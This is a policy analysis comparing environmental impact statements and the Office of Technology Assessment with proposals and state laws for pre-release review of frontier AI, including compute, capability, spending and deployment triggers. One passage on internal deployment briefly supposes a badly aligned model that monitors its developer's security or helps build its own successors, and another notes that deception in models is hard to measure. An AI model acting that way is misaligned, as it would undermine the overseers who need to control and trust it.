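# Prospective Assessment of Frontier AI: Impact Statements, Technology Assessment Offices and Pre-Release Review

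## Environmental impact statements, technology assessment and what is proposed for AI

Prospective assessment is a required examination of a technology's likely effects, done before anyone decides to build, use or release it. Scholars have proposed one for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and in 2026 the developers OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals. An earlier paper on documentation for AI services, *FactSheets* (2018), mentions the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's proposal for an algorithmic impact statement modeled on environmental law.

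Prospective assessment has two American models. One is the environmental impact statement (EIS), the detailed document that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required since 1970 before a major federal action that significantly affects the environment. The other is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an expert staff that advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. Both rest on the idea that likely effects should be assessed and written down in advance, but they have little else in common.

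### The NEPA procedure

NEPA binds federal agencies. A review begins when an agency has a proposal, such as granting a permit or funding a road, and must decide whether the law requires an environmental document. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for determination of level of review*, the agency does not need to prepare one if the action is not final, if doing so would clearly conflict with another law, or if the agency has no discretion to consider the environment.

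Most proposals that get past this point end with a categorical exclusion. This covers a class of action that the agency judges normally to have no significant effect, and for which it writes no assessment. Agencies have usually checked first for anything extraordinary about the particular site. Exclusions make up the vast majority of NEPA outcomes, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025).

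If no exclusion fits, and the agency expects no significant effect or cannot tell, it writes an environmental assessment. The law limits this to 75 pages, not counting appendices, and sets a target of one year. The assessment leads either to a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the review, or to a decision to write the full statement.

The full EIS is for proposals with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. It has to cover the likely effects, the unavoidable harms if the project went ahead, and any irreversible commitment of resources, and it has to compare a reasonable range of alternatives. The law now sets a target of two years and a limit of 150 to 300 pages. A company that wants a permit may draft the document, but the lead agency remains responsible for its contents.

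The agency must invite public comment when it announces that it will prepare an EIS. Traditionally it also published a draft, took comments on it, and answered the substantive ones in the final version, though it never had to change the statement to satisfy critics. However, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, finalized its repeal of the government-wide rules in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Each agency now follows its own procedures, and a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program shows that several have made publishing a draft optional. After the final statement, the agency issues its decision, which has typically taken the form of a "record of decision".

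### The duty to look, and the freedom to proceed

The usual authority on what the agency must do with its findings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort. In 1978 a company applied to the Forest Service for a permit to develop Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote an EIS of almost 150 pages with 12 appendices. It compared five levels of development, from none to a 16-lift resort for 10,500 skiers at a time.

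When the Forest Service circulated the draft in 1982, the state's Department of Game objected that the resort could reduce the mule deer herd, which it put at more than 30,000 animals, by over half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 percent, mainly because of building on private land outside the forest, which it did not control. In the final version, it reported the state's view, stressed how uncertain the off-site effects were, and recommended the second-largest option, a resort for 8,200 skiers. In July 1984 the regional forester decided to issue the permit.

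Four organisations appealed within the Forest Service, lost, and sued. A federal appeals court agreed with them that the Forest Service needed a finished plan for reducing the harm before it could grant the permit. It also held that if the agency could not get good information about the deer, it had to produce a "worst case analysis". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. An agency must discuss remedies in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, but it need not adopt any. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have allowed the skiing even if every deer in the herd were lost, because NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

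The Court still expected the procedure to matter. An agency that has to study the consequences is less likely to discover them after it has spent the money. Publication also warns others who can act, in this case the county, which controlled zoning in the valley. Stevens thought the procedures "almost certain to affect" what agencies decide, though this was his expectation rather than a measured effect.

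The ruling on worst cases is awkward for AI because much of the concern about frontier models is about catastrophes that nobody can estimate well. A statute that merely copied NEPA's wording would not require anyone to describe the worst case, so drafters who wanted that would have to require it expressly.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

OTA arose from a dispute between branches of government. Members of Congress were voting on technical programmes with little information beyond the testimony of the agencies that wanted the money. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint in the 1972 House debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

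A study normally began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could act alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board could also order a study, as could OTA's director after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the director was a nonvoting member. An advisory council, made up of ten outside members and the heads of two other congressional agencies, reviewed OTA's work and findings when the board asked. OTA had at most 143 staff in its last decade, and they relied heavily on contractors and outside specialists. Executive agencies had to supply information on request, and the board could issue subpoenas.

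The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its analysts gathered and weighed evidence that others had produced. An office under the same restriction could write about the risks of a frontier model but could not test the model.

A finished OTA report described a technology's probable effects, traced causes where it could, and compared the alternatives. It set out policy options without recommending any. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later defended this restraint, arguing that members of Congress often do not want to be told what to do and prefer a trustworthy account of their choices, with the pros and cons of each. A full study generally took 18 months to two years. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the statute that created it.

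NEPA applies to a particular project, or sometimes to a group of related ones, and requires the decision maker to follow a procedure. OTA could study a whole technology without waiting for a permit application, but its reports bound nobody. Similarly, an impact statement for one AI model would probably include little about effects that build up across many models and companies, such as changes in employment. A technology assessment could cover those effects, but no developer would have to wait for it or respond to it.

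### Three families of proposal

The first family of proposals would require developers to produce an impact statement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing requirements in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, the long computations that produce a model. As risks grew, regulators would require a risk assessment before each run, which outside auditors might review or conduct themselves. Eventually, some runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. This last stage, an approval gate, goes well beyond NEPA. The paper argues that the burden would be small because companies already assess risk when they plan a run. That argument is persuasive for submitting an existing assessment, but less so for an approval gate, because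 companies would also have to wait for a decision.

A second group of proposals would give Congress its own experts again. In 2019 the House voted $6.0 million to revive OTA, but the final spending act left the money out. The vote concerned technology in general, not AI specifically. A revived office would presumably study AI as OTA studied other fields, at a committee's request and without authority over individual releases.

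The third family consists of independent public assessors, which are separate from the developer and examine the model itself. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would build up CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models (called CAISI until 2026), as the main federal institution for frontier safety. The full text of the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that developers already work with the centre on evaluations before release. The proposal would make these evaluations mandatory. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, interprets it as requiring the government to evaluate a model before its release but not allowing it to block the release. This is close to NEPA's requirement to assess impacts before proceeding, except that under NEPA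 the agency planning the action writes the statement, whereas here the examiner would have no commercial interest in the model.

Some proposals fit more than one family. Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), developers would test their own models, show how they had reduced the risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework also calls for mandatory independent testing and would let the government block or delay a deployment. The tests would cover four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. NEPA requires agencies to consider any significant effects they can reasonably foresee, so a law based on Anthropic's plan would cover a much narrower range of subjects than NEPA does. It would also give officials more power.

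### Why NEPA does not already cover model training

No agency writes an EIS for a large training run, even though such a run can matter more to the public than a ski resort, because an EIS is required only for a "major federal action". The definitions that follow the U.S. Code's *E-NEPA* section limit that term to actions under "substantial Federal control and responsibility". They exclude private projects with little or no federal funding, and those in which federal involvement is too slight for an agency to control the outcome.

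The Sandy Butte development came under NEPA because the mountain was in a national forest and the developer needed a federal permit to use it. A company that trains a model with private money on private computers needs no equivalent permit. It would be less clear whether NEPA applied if a federal agency paid for a model and directed the work, or if Congress created a licence for training, since granting the licence might count as a federal action. Even then, the agency might not have to prepare a separate NEPA document, because courts excuse an agency from doing so when its own statute already provides an equivalent review.

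### Assessing a model and assessing a data centre

NEPA comes up often in arguments about AI, but nearly always in connection with buildings and power supply. The Reason Foundation, which campaigns for lighter regulation, blames environmental review for delaying the power plants that AI data centres need in its *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025). On the opposite side, the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill that would require data centres to report their environmental and energy-related effects and fine those that failed to.

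These disputes are about electricity, water and land in particular places, whereas the assessments in the three families above concern what a model could do, or help someone do, once people have it. Neither kind of assessment can replace the other, because one data centre can run many models and a developer can copy one model to data centres anywhere. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) surveyed eleven jurisdictions and found that even environmental rules for AI apply mostly to the facility and seldom to the model. A few proposals cover both. *Expert Assessment* (2025) would make an assessment of environmental and systemic risk a condition of releasing a model or building major infrastructure. Saren's *Using AI in NEPA Review* (2025) belongs to a separate literature on agencies that use AI to write their impact statements.

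### Four known problems

Anyone who copies these institutions for AI now does so when their reputation is poor. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) recounts how the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and lawmakers of both parties moved to curtail NEPA in 2025 on the premise that review obstructs progress. Critics repeatedly make four complaints.

One complaint about impact statements and technology assessment is delay. The average environmental impact statement took 4.5 years, according to an older government figure that Saren cites, and critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its reports came out after Congress had already decided. Litigation adds to the delay because a court that finds a review unlawful will ordinarily set aside the decision that rested on it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*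 explains. Another complaint is proceduralism, or paperwork for its own sake. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) see this in environmental impact statements that came to justify projects instead of holding anyone to account for their effects. Forecasts are also sometimes wrong, and agencies may now have less reason to find out. Guidance from April 2026, included in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline, lets agencies cite old reviews in support of a new categorical exclusion without first checking the predictions against what happened.

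## What legal scholars learned from environmental review for algorithms

Legal scholars tried to adapt the environmental impact statement to software before the current proposals for frontier models. They started with police departments, then considered public agencies in general, and later private firms. They mostly had in mind narrow systems that made a single kind of prediction, such as who might commit a crime or repay a loan. Even for these systems, they came to doubt how much a required assessment could achieve.

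### What a police department would have had to publish

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of the people they considered most likely to be involved in a shooting. Selbst (2018) warned in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* that such systems can reproduce old discrimination. If officers have patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, their records will show more crime there, and the software will send them back. Departments had no incentive to check for this, and often did not know whether the software worked. Two independent evaluations, in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, had found no benefit over traditional policing.

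Existing law offered little help. The Fourth Amendment limits searches and arrests, but in *Whren v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court held that an officer's racial motive does not invalidate an otherwise lawful stop. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not cover unintentional discrimination.

Selbst also considered a new statute modelled on employment discrimination law, under which a plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately burdens a protected group. The defendant can then argue that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. A prediction model that works reasonably well will usually meet the legitimate purpose requirement, and a better alternative may be impossible to identify. Suppose that 95 percent of the names on a heat list belonged to black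 men. Without reliable independent data on who was at risk, a court could not tell how much of the imbalance came from bad data, the model's design, and real differences in exposure to violence.

Selbst proposed requiring the department to produce the missing information before it adopted a system. His "algorithmic impact statement" took most of its contents from the NEPA regulations of the time. The department would compare the reasonable alternatives, explain the design choices behind each, and measure how well each one worked and how unevenly it affected different groups. It would not have to explain how the algorithm worked internally. It would also have to assess the option of adopting nothing, which would show whether the software improved on existing police practice. The draft would name the department's preferred option and describe ways to reduce the harm. Selbst thought Chicago's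 original plan to offer social services to people on its list was a good example of such a measure, but the police used the list for surveillance instead. The public would comment first on what the statement should cover and then on the draft.

Selbst departed from NEPA on the role of the courts. He considered it a weakness that *Robertson* leaves agencies free to proceed. He wanted the statute to give explicit extra weight to preventing discrimination, so that a judge could examine the department's choice as well as its paperwork.

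He conceded that the statements would be expensive for small departments, which most commonly have ten or fewer officers. But he replied that they probably have little need for predictive software and might be considering it only because it is cheap. A department might also avoid the full statement if standard tests showed that its system had no significant discriminatory effect, much as agencies do under NEPA. He accepted, however, that a statement could reveal serious discrimination without ending it.

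### Five stages for public agencies

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, extended the idea to every public agency that uses automated systems to make or inform decisions. They wrote for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Their process has five stages:

1. The agency reviews a system before committing to use it, even if the system is a gift. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.
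2. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system and describes the systems it has or wants. It assesses each for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and proposes how outside researchers will get access.
3. The public comments on these disclosures.
4. Anyone who thinks that the agency concealed a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body or go to court.
5. The agency renews the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with new opportunities to comment and challenge.

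Reisman and colleagues included the challenge stage because they feared that agencies would otherwise treat the assessment as a formality. They wanted a successful challenge to be able to stop an agency from using a system that failed the people it affected, which is more than NEPA offers. Vendors would have to waive trade secrecy over information such as test results.

The scholars also saw that a careless definition could cover almost any software. An official who types up notes from an important meeting and runs a spell-checker has used an automated tool, but nobody would benefit from an impact assessment of the spell-checker. They proposed letting each agency define the systems it covers by function. An education department, for example, might cover tools that evaluate the performance of individual teachers. This works well for a tool with one function but is harder to apply to a general-purpose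 model, which can correct an official's spelling and then evaluate a teacher.

### How firms absorb a procedural duty

Private companies build almost all algorithmic systems, including those that governments use. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst asked what would happen if the law required these companies to write impact assessments. He thought the approach suited projects whose effects are unknown and hard to measure, where the creators could estimate those effects but have too little reason to, and the public cannot otherwise learn about them.

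Selbst distinguishes two aims of impact assessment. The first is to make the people who build a system think about its harms early, while it is still easy to change. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that regulators and the public can learn from it. He expects early thinking to improve systems only in organisations that already feel a social obligation, but he thinks the records are worth having whatever a company's motives.

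Selbst is pessimistic about the first aim because, under a procedural approach, the company that has to follow the prescribed steps also decides what they mean in practice. He relies on Lauren Edelman's research into employment discrimination law. Employers responded to vague legal duties by setting up diversity offices and training courses, and talked more about the risk of lawsuits than about justice. These visible efforts came to substitute for equal treatment, and judges accepted them as evidence of compliance. Selbst sees signs of the same process in technology companies' "AI ethics" programmes. Even when everyone acts in good faith, ethics staff have to justify their work to people who are responsible for profits, so discussion tends to shift from whether to build a product to how to adjust it.

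Selbst's main remedy is to require some minimum results by law, because a company can reinterpret an instruction to consider fairness more easily than a specific standard. But specific standards also encourage companies to do no more than the law requires and to see the regulator as an opponent, even though the regulator depends on companies to volunteer what they know.

Selbst illustrates what a good record should contain with a study by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas of a company that found potential customers for car dealers who offered finance. The company's data scientists first aimed to keep the dealers' business, then to find better leads, then the best leads for each dealer, and then people likely to get finance. The available credit data came only in broad, overlapping ranges, so the team finally tried to predict whether a person's credit score was above or below 500. Someone who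 saw only the finished model would not know about these choices, and Selbst wants an assessment to let readers reconstruct them.

Selbst's optimism about records is harder to extend to frontier AI. He argues that regulators can learn a lot even if some firms comply badly, because once enough similar companies have reported, each further report adds little. Only a few companies build frontier models, so one or two evasive ones would leave a large gap in what regulators learn. A company worried about lawsuits may also leave out the reasoning that regulators need. However, Selbst predicts hollow compliance largely by analogy with employment and privacy law, and assessments of AI might turn out better.

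### Who decides what counts as an impact

Even an honest assessor has to decide what to measure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish the impacts that assessors measure from the harms that people suffer. An environmental assessment might estimate how much of a pollutant a project would add to a river, compared with what the river would otherwise contain. It would not directly measure the harm, such as people falling ill from the water or being unable to eat crops grown with it. Connecting the two requires chemists who can trace the pollutant through the groundwater, clinicians who know what it does to the body, and psychologists who know how it affects children's learning. A project can pass its assessment and still hurt people if the measured impact is a poor substitute for the harm.

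Tests of frontier models also rely on substitutes for the harm people worry about. A model's score on virology questions is easy to record, but it is only indirect evidence of how much the model would help an attacker.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that affected communities and experts from several fields should help decide which impacts count. They also argue that an assessment does not hold anyone to account unless some "forum" can judge it and demand changes. In human rights assessments, a company often commissions the study and decides for itself which findings to act on. Several of the same researchers expand on these ideas in *Assembling Accountability* (2021).

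Selbst found that none of the proposals he reviewed had a workable plan for involving affected people. Companies lack expertise in identifying which communities their products will harm, and community groups often lack the technical and legal knowledge to take part. Advocates who audit systems from outside often have to devise their own methods because they lack full access, according to Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*. Frontier models pose a further difficulty because they may affect almost everyone.

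Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, questions the broader decision to treat AI's harms as risks to manage. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to fix the technology's problems, so it gives little attention to the option of not using it. It handles hard-to-quantify harms badly, and it can make a political choice, such as how much discrimination to tolerate, look like a technical one. It also usually doesn't compensate injured people, whereas lawsuits can do so and can help the law respond to unforeseen harms.

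These criticisms apply more to some assessment laws than to others. Kaminski identifies at least four models of risk regulation, including democratic oversight, where she places NEPA, and companies' own risk management. The impact statement Selbst proposed for police would at least have required departments to consider publicly the option of not adopting the software. An assessment that a company writes for its own managers need not consider that option or be made public.

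### The dentist and the loan model

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* that impact assessments suit narrow systems but make almost no sense for general-purpose ones. The essay, published in Hyperdimensional after the November 2024 election, criticized a group of state bills that would make businesses assess AI systems for discrimination before deploying them. Only Colorado's bill had passed by then.

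Ball starts with a case where he finds an assessment reasonable. A bank wants to train a model on its old loan records to predict who will repay. Those records may reflect past discrimination, since until 1974 a lender could refuse a woman who had no male co-signer. The bank knows what the model is for, and introducing it is a large project anyway, so a little more bureaucracy matters little.

He then imagines the owner of a small dental practice in 2026 who asks a new general-purpose model to help with invoices and routine forms. The owner gives it sample paperwork and a few invented patient records, and it completes the forms within seconds. After about 15 seconds it has designed a system that could cut the office's paperwork time by 80 percent, with the code and a plan for reorganising the staff. In the next 45 seconds it goes beyond the request by reading research on dental spending,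 building a statistical model of what each patient will need, and proposing a pricing scheme that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent.

The dentist must ask whether any of this could have "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on patients' access to care or what they pay. It probably could, so the law requires an impact assessment and a risk management plan. The assessment has to state the system's purpose and intended uses, but the dentist has only just discovered what the system can do and doesn't know which of its suggestions to adopt. Experience with the system would help, but the dentist must write the assessment before getting it. Ball calls this a Catch-22. The dentist could ask the AI to write the documents, but if those documents might also affect patients, that use could need its own assessment. The law allows updates, but the dentist would always need a fixed plan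 for a tool whose main advantage is its flexibility.

Ball expects larger firms to respond by centralising decisions about AI, sending them to cautious committees, and monitoring employees so that nobody experiments. They would then keep to an approved plan for too long, and the benefits of AI would spread more slowly. Colorado's law had not yet taken effect when he made these predictions. He recommends that such laws exempt generative foundation models like ChatGPT completely and cover only intentional discrimination.

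### Whether the objection applies to developers

Most of the dentist's difficulties arise because the dentist uses the model but did not build it and has no staff who can test it. In an earlier Hyperdimensional post, *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Ball complained that most of these laws place the burden on the "deployer", often the business that uses a system, rather than the company that made it. This could be a reason to move the duty to the developer instead of abolishing it. Selbst's reasoning also supports this, since he wants assessments from the people who know enough to estimate the effects.

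A developer cannot list every use of a general-purpose model either, so an assessment based on intended uses would also fail there. But a developer can test the model's capabilities. Anthropic's proposed framework concentrates on four dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a tester can check whether a model would help with these without having to anticipate its uses in fields such as dentistry. The Catch-22 also disappears, because the developer can run the model privately before releasing it. One well-funded company would do the work once, whereas Ball's scenario involves hundreds of thousands of businesses. None of this contradicts Ball's essay, which expressly sets aside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill aimed at developers of the largest models.

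The objection is stronger against asking developers to predict harms that depend on how people use a model. No test before release could establish whether one dental practice would overcharge some group of patients. Someone closer to the patients would have to check, and the example does not show that this is impossible. The AI handled the dentist's paperwork and, separately, built a model to predict patients' needs and set prices. That pricing model is a narrow system much like the bank's. A law could let the dentist experiment freely and require an assessment only before the practice used the model to charge real patients, when its purpose would be clear. Ball's best answer is probably that most businesses are ill-equipped to judge bias across their many uses of a language model, and that a small practice might not notice when it needed an assessment.

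Ball also argued in the earlier post that the only coherent way to judge an algorithm is to compare it with the human decisions it would replace. Selbst's requirement to assess the option of adopting no algorithm provides for that comparison, so Ball's argument applies more to badly drafted laws than to impact assessment itself.

In the comments below the essay, one reader responded to the dentist example by calling it irresponsible to rebuild a business around a system that its owner does not understand. The reader also worried about having no required checks at all, even if an impact assessment was a bad one. Another suggested that the AI could monitor its own effects on protected groups and propose remedies, perhaps once a year. That would replace the forecast with monitoring, which the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen had already recommended for NEPA. The dentist would not have to guess,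 but some patients might pay unfair prices before anyone found the problem.

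## Which event should start a review

Legislators have to choose the trigger, the event or threshold that makes an assessment compulsory. Under NEPA, the trigger is a federal agency's proposal to act. Private AI development has no equivalent, and possible triggers range from the plan for a training run to the size of the company. Companies that train frontier models employ lawyers to watch for when an assessment is due.

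An early review leaves the developer more room to change course but gives the assessor less information. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and American judges had already faced it under NEPA. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), a federal appeals court considered the government's programme to develop the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The commission was willing to write impact statements for individual plants, but the court required one for the whole research programme. It asked how soon the technology might be commercially feasible, how much useful information about its effects existed, how far the spending was closing off alternatives, and how severe the effects could be. A frontier training run deserves an early review by these tests,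 because it commits a lot of money and can lead to a product within months. The case for early review is weakest on the question of information, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

Three states have laws with nearly identical triggers. *California SB 53* (2025) is already in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as amended by a State Assembly bill (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) phases in its main duties in 2027 and 2028. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary review in June 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would make some duties compulsory. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold than any of the American laws.

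### Planning a training run

When a developer plans a training run, it knows the budget, the data and the number of chips. Smaller trial models help it predict general performance, but not which dangerous skills the full model will have. The developer can still change nearly everything at this stage, including whether to train the model at all.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) used this trigger, requiring companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. In California and New York, which partly keep this approach, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model and intends to use enough computation to pass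 the threshold. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act omit the wording about intention, so it is less clear whether they cover a developer before its run passes the threshold.

A company could easily understate its plan by describing a training run that stops just short of the threshold for review, then extending it later. A cloud provider's records could expose this. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have placed obligations on providers of computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Such records are a weaker check on developers that own their data centres.

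### Counting training computation

A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. The legal thresholds apply to the total number of operations used in training, not the speed of the computer.

A developer can estimate the total before it starts. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. This gives the usual approximation:

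C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters used for each token, and D the number of tokens. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. An auditor can make a separate estimate from the hardware. If each of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

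When a training run passes the threshold, the developer has a partly trained model to test and can still stop or change the later stages. But nothing special happens to the model at 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research shows that models above this line are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

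The count also depends on choices that a statute has to settle. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computation used to generate synthetic training data, repeat work after a failed run, or run experiments that do not improve the model. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all its later operation might count as training. Two states could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose the answers that give the lowest count.

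### Why the count has become a weaker measure

Thresholds based on training computation made the most sense when nearly all of that computation went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that later training once used about 1 percent of the total, but that by 2025 industry observers put its share at 10 to 20 percent. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act therefore also count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Small amounts of reinforcement learning can improve a model considerably.

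None of these laws counts the computation a model uses when it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it had more time to work on a problem. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and their training totals are a poor guide to what the group can do.

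Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates another gap. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, but the 2026 amendment dropped that provision.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful future models will probably exceed today's thresholds, but they worry that as computation gets cheaper, many ordinary models will exceed them too and take up regulators' time. A threshold can therefore still help identify models that deserve a closer look, but being below it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

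### Measuring a dangerous capability

A more direct trigger is a test for the dangerous capability itself. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". After such a test, the assessor has evidence of what the model can do. The developer can still add safeguards or withhold the model, but the capability already exists and someone could steal the model.

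If reaching a capability threshold triggers a review, the simplest way for developers to avoid one is not to test for the capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would discourage developers from investigating their models and disclosing what they find. They add that researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying tendencies, such as deception, and that a model's abilities are hardest to determine while it is still training.

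Government testing removes some of the incentive to avoid bad news, but under the order developers choose whether to submit a model. The Congressional Research Service identifies possible gaps if major developers decline or officials define coverage narrowly. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just under the threshold, but also harder for anyone else to judge whether it is sensible. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, reports that senators have complained about the opaque standards.

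A law could use computation or company size to decide who must test, then use the results to decide how deep the review should go. This would avoid rewarding companies for not testing their models. Similarly, under NEPA, an agency can use a short environmental assessment to decide whether it needs to write a full impact statement.

### Internal use, release and later changes

Before internal deployment, a developer has a working model that it can still keep from everyone outside the company, but the model may already be able to do damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, and a badly aligned model that monitors the company's security or helps create its own successors. A review triggered by public release would come too late in both cases. But the first day of internal deployment is hard to identify, since employees try out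 a model throughout development and a company could describe almost any use as testing. The state laws avoid this problem by requiring large developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments on a schedule, normally every three months.

Public release is easier to observe than earlier events, and the developer knows more about the model by then. The developer can still change the safeguards or postpone the launch. It can later withdraw a model offered only through its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. The main way to avoid this trigger is to keep the model in-house.

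The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a private preview for a few customers counts. They exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation, which protects outside testing but might tempt a company to call its early customers testers. The developer may publish its report on the day of deployment, so this trigger doesn't give anyone else time to read the report first. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", and that release may come well before the public one.

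A developer that adds tools to a model or retrains it after release has evidence from real use, and can hold back the change even if the original model is already widely available. The state laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but largely leave developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set criteria. The Act's own definition includes releasing the weights or adding a feature, if the change "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is circular, because someone must assess the risk to find out whether the Act requires an assessment.

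### Counting users or regulating the company

*The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) describes another threshold, based on the number of commercial users. A large user base provides evidence that no laboratory test can, and this threshold suits harms that grow with use, such as many businesses depending on one faulty model. It comes too late for biological weapons, where a single user could be enough to cause the harm. A developer might also keep its own count low by reaching the public through other companies' products.

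Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a company's spending as the trigger. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the leading companies change less quickly than their models and that legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. A high threshold would also exempt start-ups.

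Their stronger reason is that many risks do not belong to a single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm or to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might own one model that acts skilfully on its own and a weaker one that contains the knowledge to make a biological weapon, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its maker does.

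The banking comparison supports continuous supervision of large developers, but it does not settle when they should write an assessment. Annual spending determines which companies have duties, but the law must also set an event or schedule for fulfilling them. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that entity-based rules should be the only ones.

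Companies can try to stay below a size threshold by dividing their business among subsidiaries, so the state laws count the combined revenue of affiliates. The FRONTIER Act combines both their revenue and their AI spending, however the spending is classified in their accounts. Revenue is an unreliable measure for a company funded by investment. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI but sold nothing would not be a large developer under any of the state laws. It would have only the basic duties under the FRONTIER Act, whose upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it fully.

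### Triggers in current laws and proposals

| Law or proposal | Model threshold | Threshold for a large developer | What makes a document or review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | More than 10^26 training operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Deploying a new or substantially modified model; internal-risk summaries normally every three months |
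| RAISE Act, New York State Assembly | Same | Same | Same, plus a disclosure statement before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a model in New York |
| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | Same | Same | Same, with the disclosure statement from 2027, and a safety framework and yearly audits from 2028 |
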